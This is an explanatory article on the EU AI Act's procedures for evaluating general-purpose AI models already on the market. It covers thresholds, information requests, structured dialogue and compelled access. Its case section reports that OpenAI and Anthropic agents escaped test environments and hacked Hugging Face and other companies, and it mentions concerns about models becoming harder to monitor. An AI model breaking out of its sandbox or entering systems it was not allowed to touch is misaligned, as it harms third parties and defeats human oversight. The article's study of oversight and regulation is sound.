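# How regulators evaluate general-purpose AI models already on the market: information requests, structured dialogue and compelled access

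## What the regulator is checking, and with what powers

In an ex-post evaluation, a regulator tests an AI model that is already on the market, or has independent experts test it. The alternative is prior approval, where a company must satisfy an authority before it can release a model. The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has the most detailed procedure for ex-post evaluations. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and covers AI generally, with one chapter on general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

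Only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can enforce that chapter. It does so through its AI Office, which has sole authority over these models, according to the European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026). The Office is part of the Commission, so its acts are legally the Commission's. A national authority that needs a provider's documents can ask the Office to request them on its behalf.

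The Commission has been able to compel providers since 2 August 2026, but no case has yet been completed. Stanciuc (2026) reported on 6 December, in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month. The two companies' AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and three other firms.

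### Which models and which companies

Under Article 3(63) of the Act, a general-purpose AI model is one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. These properties can't be measured directly, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rule of thumb based on training compute, the number of arithmetic steps (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used in training. A model probably counts if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

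A common estimate of training compute multiplies the number of parameters (the learned numbers that make up the model) by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text, and then by six. A model with one billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10⁹ × 1.7 × 10¹³, or about 10²³, floating-point operations (FLOP). The threshold is only an indication. A smaller model counts as general-purpose if it turns out to handle a wide range of tasks, and a model that can only transcribe speech does not count even at 10²⁴ FLOP.

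Stricter duties apply to models with systemic risk, meaning risk that is specific to the most advanced models and could affect the EU market, public health, safety, security or fundamental rights on a large scale. Under Article 51(2), a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP of cumulative compute is presumed to have the capabilities that bring such risk unless its provider shows otherwise. This threshold is a hundred times the first, and a model with 100 billion parameters trained on the same 17 trillion tokens would reach it. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a body of independent experts that advises the AI Office.

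The Commission concedes in its guidelines that compute is an imperfect proxy for capability. But developers know the number early, because they budget compute before a large training run starts. A provider that expects to cross 10²⁵ floating-point operations must therefore notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing it, which can be before training has finished. With the notification, the provider may argue that its model is not among the most advanced, using actual or forecast benchmark results. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It cannot argue that safeguards take the model out of the category. This seems right, since much of an evaluation would test whether the safeguards work.

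More providers may use this route over time. The standard for "most advanced" rises as the field progresses, but the 10²⁵ threshold stays the same until the Commission changes it, so a growing share of the models above the threshold will probably fall short of that standard.

The provider is the company or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, for money or for free. It can be based anywhere, but a provider outside the EU must normally appoint a representative inside it. Placing on the market covers downloads and access through an API (application programming interface, which lets software send inputs to a model and receive its outputs). According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it can also cover a model that a company uses only internally, if the internal process is essential to a service for others or affects people's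 rights in the EU. A firm that adapts somebody else's model becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute, so the chapter doesn't apply to most businesses that build on these models.

The Commission treats everything the provider does after the start of the large pre-training run, including updates after release, as part of a single model's lifecycle. An evaluator may therefore find that the model has changed since the provider wrote its documents, even though it is legally the same model.

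### The duties

*Article 53*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, lists the duties of every provider. A provider must keep up-to-date technical documentation on the model's architecture, training process, data, computing resources and energy consumption, and give it to the AI Office on request. It must give a second set of documents to companies that want to build the model into their products. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to respect rights holders' opt-outs, and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Providers of open-source models with public weights (the learned parameters, which let anyone run and modify the model) are exempt from both documentation duties, unless the model carries systemic risk.

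*Article 55* adds more demanding obligations for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave). They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack.

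An official can judge a training summary by reading it. The official can also read whether a provider tested its model for, say, help with cyberattacks, and what it reported finding. Documents are much less useful for judging whether the tests were hard enough, or whether a safeguard the company reported as effective would stop a determined user. Somebody has to run the model to find that out, which is why access matters mainly for the Article 55 duties.

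Both articles are short and general. The 2025 Code of Practice gives specific measures for meeting them, and a provider may sign it to demonstrate compliance. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. She reports that X signed only the chapter on safety and security and that Meta did not sign. A provider that does not sign has the same duties and must show the Commission another adequate means of fulfilling them.

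Signatories to the Code mostly gain a known standard to be assessed against and some goodwill from the Commission. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) notes that the Commission has promised signatories increased trust and told non-signatories to expect more information requests and more detailed ones. Until August 2026, the Commission also treated signatories that had not yet fully implemented the Code as acting in good faith. Under Article 53(4), complying with harmonised European standards gives a provider a formal presumption of conformity, but signing the Code does not.

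### Supervision after release, and what it costs

Providers don't need the Commission's permission to release a general-purpose model, and the Commission described its aim for the first year as getting models onto the EU market "without delay". The rules differ for some AI systems, which are products built on models, such as chatbots. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments to the Act, makes the AI Office responsible for testing certain high-risk systems before they go on sale.

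There is a decent case for supervising models after release rather than licensing them beforehand. Licensing works best when the authority can specify in advance what a product must and must not do, and the Commission found it infeasible even to list the tasks that make a model general-purpose. Models also keep changing after release, so an approval would become outdated or need constant renewal. And a licensing office has to examine every model in its remit, while a supervisor can choose which ones to examine.

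That last point matters because the Commission has few staff. A Commission official told Soares in July 2026 that the AI Office had 145 people, including 38 in its AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. The Commission wanted 38 more, subject to the 2027 budget. If every new frontier model had to wait for an office of that size to review it, some companies would presumably release in Europe last.

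Waiting until a model is on the market has equally clear drawbacks. The model can cause harm before the regulator first tests it. If the provider has published the weights, a later order to withdraw the model does little about the copies already made. The regulator also loses its best source of leverage, which is the company's need for a licence before it can sell. A company that is already selling its model has reasons to stall, so the Commission needs legal compulsion to get the access that a licensing authority could get by withholding approval.

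Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes any research, testing or development on a model before it reaches the market (reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission*, 2026). Constantin reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (October 2026) that lawyers disagree over whether the Act applies to the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents, and that some argue the research exemption covers them.

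The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but it is hard to say how far this limit helps. Article 3(57) defines such testing as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or other simulated environment. An agent that breaks out of a simulation and into a real company does not fit neatly inside or outside that definition. In its guidelines, the Commission dates the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk from the start of the large pre-training run, long before any release. That reading is in tension with the exemption, and the guidelines do not bind providers. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative answer.

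### The powers and the dates

The Commission's powers run from mild to severe, and a case can stop at any of them.

| Step | Article of the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Information request | 91 |
| Structured dialogue (optional) | 91(2), 92(7), 93(2) |
| Evaluation, with access to the model | 92 |
| Request for measures, up to withdrawal from the market | 93 |
| Fine | 101 |

The AI Office may start a structured dialogue before it requests information, access or measures. A separate article covers each case, and the dialogue is always optional. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

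*Article 92* of the AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a model, appoint experts and demand access. It leaves the practical arrangements to an implementing act, a form of secondary law that the Commission adopts under the scrutiny of a committee and that can add detail to the AI Act but cannot change it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) is that act, based on Article 92(6), on evaluations, and Article 101(6), on fining proceedings. It sets out what a decision demanding access must specify, how the Commission selects experts, how a provider answers preliminary findings (the written statement of a suspected breach) and how long the Commission has to impose a fine.

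Article 5(3) of the Implementing Regulation comes close to that limit. It allows the Commission to order urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before opening proceedings and based on an initial finding of infringement. In an emergency, this would give the Commission almost a veto in a system that otherwise supervises models after the fact. But the two articles on which the Regulation is based concern arrangements for evaluations and safeguards in fining proceedings, so a provider subject to such an order could argue that the Commission had given itself a new power.

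The duties in Articles 53 and 55 began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. The Implementing Regulation was published in the Official Journal on 21 July 2026 but entered into force on 10 August, so for eight days the Commission could demand access before the detailed rules for doing so were in force. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

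The Digital Omnibus entered into force in the same weeks, on 27 July 2026 according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It is best known for postponing the rules on high-risk AI systems. It did not change the articles on classification and duties (51 to 55), supervising models (88 to 94) or fines (101). The Commission's consolidated text of 27 July shows no amendment to Article 92 or *Article 91*. The nearest change is to Article 56(6), which now requires the Commission to assess whether a code of practice covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55 and to publish the result.

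The Omnibus may still affect model evaluations indirectly. It gave the AI Office exclusive supervision, with some exceptions, of AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model. For those systems, officials can enter and seal business premises in the EU and question staff. Articles 91 and 92 give no similar powers over models. But the new Article 75a(8) limits the use of what inspectors collect only to the purposes of the AI Act, which include the rules on models. On its face, evidence from an inspection of a chatbot could therefore be used in a case about its underlying model.

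## When an evaluation may be opened

Article 92(1) of the AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, gives the Commission two legal grounds for evaluating a model. Under point (a), its AI Office may evaluate a model to check whether the provider is meeting its duties, where "the information gathered pursuant to Article 91 is insufficient". Under point (b), it may evaluate one to investigate systemic risks at EU level, "in particular following a qualified alert" from the scientific panel. In both cases, the AI Office must first consult the AI Board, a body of representatives from the member states.

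Under point (a), the Commission can evaluate any general-purpose model, but only after making a formal information request. Point (b) requires no earlier request but covers only models with systemic risk. The words "in particular" suggest that triggers other than an alert, such as a serious incident or a worrying piece of published research, could be enough. The Commission therefore has fairly wide discretion to evaluate the most advanced models.

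### What counts as insufficient

In the European Commission's text, Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documentation that a provider must keep under Articles 53 and 55, plus any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline, and list the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A provider's lawyers can reply on its behalf, but the provider remains fully responsible for what they send.

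The Act doesn't define "insufficient". Information is clearly insufficient if the provider misses the deadline or skips half the questions. It is less clear whether information is insufficient when the provider answers every question but the Commission still can't tell whether the provider has complied, for instance because the documents don't show how hard the provider's tests were.

Even if this second case counts, the condition would still rule out evaluations that would add nothing to the paperwork, which seems a sensible purpose for it. A provider could object that documents always leave some doubt about how a model behaves, so if doubt were enough, the condition would never stop an evaluation. But an official can check compliance with most of the duties in Article 53 on paper, so the condition would still matter for those duties.

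There is also political pressure for the broader reading. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders from three civil society groups (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain), two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories argue that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify claims about matters such as compute use and evaluation results. If they are right, even a flawless reply to an information request gives the regulator only the provider's own account.

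The AI Office makes the judgement in the first instance and needs no outside approval, but its request for access must state reasons, and the provider can later go to court. EU courts tend to give the Commission some latitude on technical questions, but they expect to see its reasoning. In practice the Commission would probably need to show what it asked, what it received and what it still could not determine. The drafting of the first request is therefore important, because if the Commission never asked how a company tested a safeguard, it will struggle to argue that the company's answer on that point was insufficient.

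Only information gathered under Article 91 counts, so documents that a provider hands over voluntarily don't satisfy the condition for opening an evaluation, however inadequate they are. A provider that wants to delay an evaluation might cooperate informally for as long as possible, then answer the formal request in instalments while promising more. The request's deadline limits this tactic but doesn't prevent it, because a small office also needs time to read what arrives.

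For a model with systemic risk, the Commission can avoid this argument by relying on point (b). But an evaluation under (b) investigates risk, while one under (a) assesses compliance, and Article 92 does not settle whether the results of a risk investigation can prove a breach. A careful Commission would therefore probably cite both grounds.

### Consulting the Board

The Board can advise against an evaluation but can't block it. Article 92 sets no form or deadline for the consultation. The rules are slightly confusing after an alert, because *Article 90*, in the European Commission's text, lets the Commission use its powers "after having informed the Board", which is less than consulting it. But Article 92(1) states the duty to consult before it lists the two grounds for an evaluation, so it is safer to consult every time. EU courts generally treat a compulsory consultation as an essential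 procedural requirement, and a provider could ask them to annul a decision taken without one.

According to Uuk, the Board met on 18 November 2026 and expects to meet next in early March. Uuk's account of the November meeting mentions no plan to evaluate a particular model. To start an evaluation over the winter, the Commission would presumably have to consult the Board in writing or call an extra meeting.

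### Alerts from the scientific panel

The scientific panel has 60 members, whom the Commission announced on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The panel can send the AI Office a qualified alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for classification as a model with systemic risk. The alert must describe the facts and the panel's reasons, and give a contact point for the provider.

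The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the panel's procedures. An alert needs the support of a simple majority of members (31 of 60). The Regulation justifies this threshold by citing an alert's possible implications for the provider. Twenty-five experts who agreed that a model was dangerous therefore could not issue an alert, although they could still tell the AI Office informally.

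The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to process it, under the rule reproduced in Springlex's *Article 19 Handling of qualified alerts* (2025). It must then either launch measures under Articles 91 to 93 or close the alert, and it can ask the panel member behind the alert for more information before deciding. The panel therefore gets a fast decision, but the AI Office may decide to do nothing or to send one more information request. The European Commission's *Recital 163* says alerts "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations". That sounds more automatic than the articles themselves, and recitals explain a law but are not binding.

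The panel needs evidence to write a convincing alert, but has limited means of getting it. It can hold hearings. It can also ask the Commission to request information from a provider, if a rapporteur (the member leading a task) makes the request and at least a third of the members (20 people) support it. The AI Office then decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate, and can refuse it over data security or confidentiality.

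These rules make the panel less independent of the Commission than it first appears. Members may prepare an alert on their own initiative, but the Commission appoints the rapporteurs after consulting the panel's chair, and its Regulation provides pay only for tasks that the AI Office has requested. An outside alert would be most valuable when the AI Office has overlooked a model, but the panel's members might well have to prepare it unpaid and mostly from public evidence.

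Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* that the Commission had planned to rely heavily on alerts to monitor models during the year between the start of the duties and the start of its own powers. The panel had no members until June 2026, so it could not have issued an alert for ten of those twelve months.

No qualified alert is publicly known. The European Commission's page on the panel, last updated on 5 November 2026, mentions none, though it records a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping control, the difficulty of monitoring them, and recursive self-improvement (AI systems speeding up the development of better AI). The absence of a public alert is weak evidence that none exists, because the Regulation requires publication of the panel's opinions and recommendations, with exceptions for confidential material,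 but does not expressly require publication of alerts.

In October, the panel's members told the Commission that leading labs were investing in ever more powerful models with inadequate cybersecurity and safety practices, and that many incidents might be going unreported. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) describes these concerns in its summary of reporting by Euronews. They don't amount to an alert because they are about the whole industry, and the panel would have to identify a specific model and the risk it poses.

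### Complaints, insiders and incident reports

The AI Office can also begin an investigation on its own initiative, after routine monitoring or at the request of a national market surveillance authority. Companies that build products on somebody else's model, known as downstream providers, have a right to complain about the model's provider under Article 89(2), reproduced in Springlex's *Article 89 Monitoring actions* (2024). A complaint must identify the provider's contact point, the relevant facts and provisions, and the reasons for suspecting an infringement.

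On 31 July 2026 the Commission published a form for these complaints, which a company signs and sends by email. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) accepts only complaints about models already on the EU market, and complainants must identify themselves. PPC Land, a trade news site for the advertising industry, notes that the accused provider can get access to the file when exercising its rights of defence. A small company that complains about a supplier it depends on could therefore be identified to that supplier. Companies that have already switched to another model seem most likely to use the channel.

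The AI Office has two other channels. One is a general complaints tool for certain AI systems, but the European Commission excludes infringements of Articles 53 to 55 from it. The other is a whistleblower tool for people with a professional connection to a provider. It is the only one of the three that allows anonymity, and its secure inbox lets the AI Office ask anonymous whistleblowers follow-up questions. An employee who knows that a company's reported test results look better than the actual ones could be more useful to the AI Office than the company's formal replies.

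These arrangements leave out some people with good reasons to complain. An academic who discovers a dangerous flaw in a model has no dedicated channel for reporting a breach of the model rules and no formal right to complain under Article 89(2). The same is true of a company whose systems an AI agent has attacked, unless the company also builds products on the agent's model. Both can still write to the AI Office.

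The remaining source is the providers themselves, which Article 55 requires to report serious incidents involving models with systemic risk. These reports can be early and detailed, but they depend on the company noticing an incident and deciding that it is serious enough to report, which is why the panel worries about unreported incidents. No report or complaint from any of these sources obliges the Commission to evaluate a model, but any of them could give it reasons to do so under point (b).

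### The first case

The events behind the first case happened before the Commission had its enforcement powers. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and breached Hugging Face. The Next Web reported that two models were involved, including the company's flagship, Sol. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, OpenAI notified the EU of the hack under the AI Act. A company may notify as a precaution, without admitting that the Act applies.

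The disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own cybersecurity evaluation runs. It found six in which its models had entered outside systems. These runs belonged to three incidents, the earliest from April, according to the article *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*.

The AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests were titled "Simple request for information" and that providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55. "Simple" seems to refer to the consequences of ignoring a request. According to Euractiv, if a provider doesn't reply, the Commission can send a further request, and the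 provider risks a fine for silence only after that.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, confirmed the requests to Euractiv that same week. The Commission asked developers of the most advanced models how they protect them from theft, whether by humans or by AI. It also asked how much access they give external evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor the use of their models after release. Separately, it asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Some had not published the required summary of their training data, and others had ignored informal questions about copyright. Virkkunen said that some providers had not received a request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. She did not name any companies.

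On 9 October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) named OpenAI and Anthropic as companies from which the Commission had demanded information. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) attributes this to an interview in which Virkkunen also said that several Chinese companies had received binding requests. According to Constantin, she told the scientific panel the same day that the security questions covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

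Five days later, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating the two companies over the hacks. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of that report, the AI Office had sent its requests after finding the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. If so, this explains why the Commission moved from informal to formal questions. It would not satisfy Article 92(1)(a), which requires the Commission to find the replies to the formal requests insufficient.

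Uuk, citing the news service Rapporteur, reports that in November a Commission spokesperson described more pointed questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. Stanciuc dates the requests about the breaches to October, so it is not clear whether the Commission sent one round of questions that autumn or two.

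Bloomberg reported on the 4th, citing unnamed sources, that formal proceedings could open in December. According to Stanciuc, the sources said the opening could also slip to January. A spokesperson did not confirm the plan, saying on the record that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing both companies' replies. This implies that the AI Office had not started evaluating either company's models. Formal proceedings are a separate legal step, and Article 92 does not require an evaluation before them.

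### Whether the Act reaches a model under test

Both companies have an obvious defence in the research exemption of Article 2(8), since the incidents happened during testing. A more basic problem is that the definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63), which the European Commission's Regulation on the panel also uses, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. On its face, this means Articles 53, 55 and 92 do not apply to those models.

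Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". Bot Mutiny quotes his view that the legislators never envisaged agents escaping during tests, and that it is a stretch to say a company has put an agent into service because the agent escaped.

A Commission official, replying anonymously in the same report, said the Commission will not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and then affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. The Commission apparently compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The comparison has some force, because a research exemption makes most sense if the research stays in the lab, but it fits the purpose of the exemption better than its wording. The exemption ends when a company places a model on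 the market, which normally means supplying it to others in the course of business. OpenAI didn't supply its agents to Hugging Face in any ordinary sense. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes an effect on the EU market, but it assumes that the Act already covers the model.

The Commission has a better argument based on the models the two companies already sell. A provider must assess and mitigate the systemic risks of a marketed model, and the Commission reads that duty as starting well before release. According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which hints at this approach. The Commission would then use the test as evidence that the company had not properly assessed the risks of a product on the market, rather than regulate the test itself.

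The difficulty with this argument is that AI companies always have some model on the market while they develop the next one. If an existing product were enough to bring every internal experiment under the Act, Article 2(8) would protect only companies that had not yet put a product on the market. The Commission would need to show a real connection between the model that escaped and the one on sale.

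The defence therefore depends mainly on which models were involved and whether they were already on the EU market at the time. Sol was OpenAI's flagship, which suggests that it was on sale but doesn't establish where or since when. For Anthropic, *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* names Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an unnamed internal research model. The exemption applies only to work before release, so it shouldn't cover a model that was already on the market when it left the test environment. The defence looks strong for the internal research model, because it was not on the market.

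Companies often test models with some safeguards switched off. Even if a model has been released, its provider could argue that it never placed the version without those safeguards on the market. The Commission would answer that both versions count as a single model under its guidelines, but those guidelines are not binding.

The argument from marketed models also depends on what the companies' risk assessments covered. A company that had considered the risk of an escape during testing and taken reasonable precautions that failed would be in a much better position than one that had never considered it. The dates in Anthropic's review matter because, if the earliest incident happened in April and the company found it only through a review that began in late July, its monitoring apparently missed the problem for about three months.

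Where the damage occurred matters less, although the Commission has asked about it. Hugging Face operates globally and the OpenAI incident affected customers in the EU, according to Bot Mutiny's summary. The official's theory about escaped models depends on such facts. For the argument from marketed models, they would mainly help to show that the risk was serious enough at EU level.

The timing of the incidents could also cause trouble. They took place after the duties began but before the Commission's enforcement powers did, so a provider could argue that the Commission can't fine it for conduct in that interval. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that a company's risk assessment was still inadequate after 2 August 2026, which may be one reason it asked what the companies had changed in response.

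The Commission can evaluate a model that OpenAI or Anthropic currently sells in the EU without settling any of this first. If the model carries systemic risk, point (b) requires only that the AI Office is investigating that risk and has consulted the Board. A hack by a closely related model would be a good reason to investigate, whether or not the hack broke the law. The exemption would be a serious obstacle if the AI Office wanted access to a model the company had never released, or if the Commission tried to impose a fine for the escape itself.

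## Structured dialogue before compelled access

The AI Office can hold a structured dialogue with a provider before ordering access to its model. Under all the articles on this dialogue, the Office "may" start one, so a provider can't insist on it.

### What the law provides

In the European Commission's consolidated text, Article 91(2) allows a dialogue before an information request but doesn't specify its subjects. Article 92(7) covers the dialogue before an access request and lists three subjects: the provider's internal testing of the model, its safeguards against systemic risks, and its other internal procedures and measures for reducing those risks. The stated purpose of this dialogue is for the Office to "gather more information". Providers will obviously try to negotiate how much access the Office gets, but the article doesn't mention such negotiation.

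The third dialogue, which comes before a request for measures such as restricting a model's availability or withdrawing it, is the only one that can produce a binding result. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, if the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to mitigate that risk, the Commission may make them binding by decision and declare that there are "no further grounds for action". This option isn't available to providers of other models.

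Article 93(3) covers only commitments offered during the dialogue on measures. A provider that makes a good offer while discussing access would have to repeat it, as a formality, in a dialogue under Article 93(2). More importantly, the Commission can accept commitments without evaluating the model, although it can demand mitigation measures only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". A provider could therefore offer commitments early to avoid an evaluation. That could work well where the problem is obvious and the fix is easy to check. But if the dispute is about whether a safeguard works, the Commission would be relying on the provider's claim that it does, without having tested it.

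The Act sets no time limit for any of these dialogues and requires no agenda, minutes or publication.

### The dialogues already under way

The AI Office has held structured dialogues with providers since August 2025 under the name "technical compliance dialogues". *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, an entry in the European Commission's online FAQ, describes these dialogues with the developers of the most advanced models as "a first tool of choice". They were to continue, and if anything intensify, after the Commission gained its powers in August 2026. The Office may use those powers where the dialogues "are not sufficient".

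The phrase "technical compliance dialogue" does not appear in the articles on supervision, and it isn't clear whether such a dialogue counts as a structured dialogue. It could not have counted as one before August 2026, because those articles did not yet apply. Since then the distinction has had some practical importance, mainly because commitments offered in an informal conversation can't become binding.

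The first case has the same ambiguity. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said dialogue with companies was continuing alongside the first information requests, according to *More than 30 AI companies were covered*. But the Commission's December statement about OpenAI and Anthropic, which Stanciuc reported, mentioned only information requests. Either the talks were informal or the Commission does not think dialogue is worth mentioning as a step.

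### The case for talking first

The argument for holding a dialogue before demanding access goes roughly like this:

1. The provider knows more about its model than the AI Office does.
2. What the provider explains can show that less access, or none, would answer the Office's question.
3. EU law requires the Commission to choose the least intrusive measure that will do the job.
4. Providers cooperate better if the Office consults them first, and cooperation produces better evidence.
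5. So the Office should hold a dialogue before it demands access.

The provider clearly knows more about its model than an outsider does, because it has the training records, the test results and the people who ran the tests. An outsider who doesn't know how the company's filters fit together could spend weeks testing the wrong component. But the provider may not know the very things the Office cares about. Anthropic found its models' intrusions into outside systems only when it reviewed old test runs, so a dialogue held in June 2026 would presumably have revealed nothing about them. A provider can also use its greater knowledge to choose which facts to leave out.

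Dialogue can show that less access is enough. If the Office wants to know whether a safeguard blocks certain requests, and the provider shows that the safeguard is a separate filter outside the model, the Office may not need to look inside the model. Dialogue can also show that more access is necessary, for example if the provider admits that it never tested the version on sale. Dialogue therefore improves the access request but does not necessarily narrow it.

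Proportionality, a general principle of EU law, obliges the Commission to take the least onerous course where several would be appropriate. A dialogue is less onerous than handing over a model, but this matters only if the dialogue would also give the Commission the information it needs. Documents and explanations can rarely establish how a model behaves under attack. The principle limits how much access the Commission can demand, but it seems a stretch to derive from it a duty to hold a meeting first. In *National Panasonic* (1980), a competition case, the Court of Justice upheld a surprise inspection and rejected the company's argument that the Commission should have heard it beforehand. A provider would find it difficult to argue for a stronger right against an order for access to a model, which is less drastic in that nobody arrives unannounced.

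Evidence could settle only the claim about cooperation, and so far it is mixed. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, calls the Office's approach before August 2026 "very cooperative". But in March 2026 an AI Office official said that larger companies had been hesitant to share information, though some smaller ones had been forthcoming, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*. OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack. However, Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a required report on an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. The AI Office also judged that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered about their incidents were insufficient.

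Nearly all of this happened while the Office had no power to compel anyone. A year of friendly dialogue did not by itself make the largest companies more open, but that is only weak evidence of how they will behave when the Office can follow dialogue with an order and a fine.

### Persuasion with a sanction behind it

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite argued that regulators should start with persuasion and escalate only when it fails. They drew enforcement as a pyramid. Most cases belong at the base, where officials advise and persuade. The next levels are warnings and then fines, and the top is the loss of the licence to operate. A company that starts cooperating again moves back down.

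The reasoning is partly game theory. Punishing everyone is expensive and makes willing companies resentful, while trusting everyone lets unwilling companies exploit the regulator. If the regulator starts by cooperating and responds to each refusal with a tougher measure, a company does best by cooperating from the start. This works only if the company believes the regulator can and will use the sanctions at the top of the pyramid. In Ayres and Braithwaite's theory, the regulator can rely on persuasion because it has severe sanctions in reserve, so a year of talks without enforcement powers should have produced roughly the results it did.

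The AI Act's sequence from dialogue to information request, access, measures and fines closely resembles their pyramid. Ordering a company to withdraw its main model from the EU would be at the top. But the Commission has never used any of the upper levels against a model provider, so companies have to guess whether it would.

Robert Baldwin and Julia Black criticized the theory in *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008). They pointed out that starting with the mildest measures is a poor idea when the potential harm is catastrophic, because the regulator may not have time to escalate. They also noted that companies respond to more than the regulator's last move, including their competitors and their own internal culture. An AI company racing to release its next model may stall even when it takes the threat of a fine seriously.

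Christine Parker's *The "Compliance" Trap* (2006), a study of Australia's competition regulator, found that a regulator that treats breaches as serious wrongdoing needs politicians to agree. If business persuades them otherwise, the regulator loses political support just when it gets tough. Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator of the AI Act in the European Parliament, seems to have a similar worry. He told Soares that the Commission must give the AI Office the political backing, resources and expertise to act immediately.

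These criticisms suggest that the Office should decide case by case whether to talk to the provider first, which the word "may" allows. If a model might be causing serious harm now, it makes sense to go straight to an order. If the Office has a vague concern about a provider with a decent record, a short conversation is likely to save both sides some work.

### What dialogue costs

The most obvious drawback of structured dialogue is delay. A provider that got two months of talks before each of the information request, the access request and the request for measures would gain half a year. By then, the model might no longer be in use. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that providers can say they have fixed the issue, or that they have shut down a model and are using a different one.

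Through a dialogue, the provider also learns what worries the Office, and it can then train the model to behave well on that subject or add a filter that catches the likely test questions. The access request would reveal the concern anyway, because it must state its purpose and reasons, so this problem is smaller than people tend to think, but the dialogue gives the provider more time to act. If the provider uses that time to fix a real flaw, users benefit, although the Office may lose the evidence that the model was unsafe before. The Office can reduce these risks by keeping its actual test questions out of the dialogue and by asking the provider, at the start, to keep a copy of the version then on sale and supply its cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.

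Capture is slower and harder to detect. Officials who meet the same few companies for years, and depend on them to explain the technology, may come to see problems as the companies do. To guard against this, Ayres and Braithwaite proposed giving public-interest groups the same information as the regulator and including them in the discussions. The AI Act gives third parties no place in the dialogue. Some secrecy is unavoidable when discussing how to defeat a safeguard, but the Office could at least report that it held a dialogue, with whom and how it ended.

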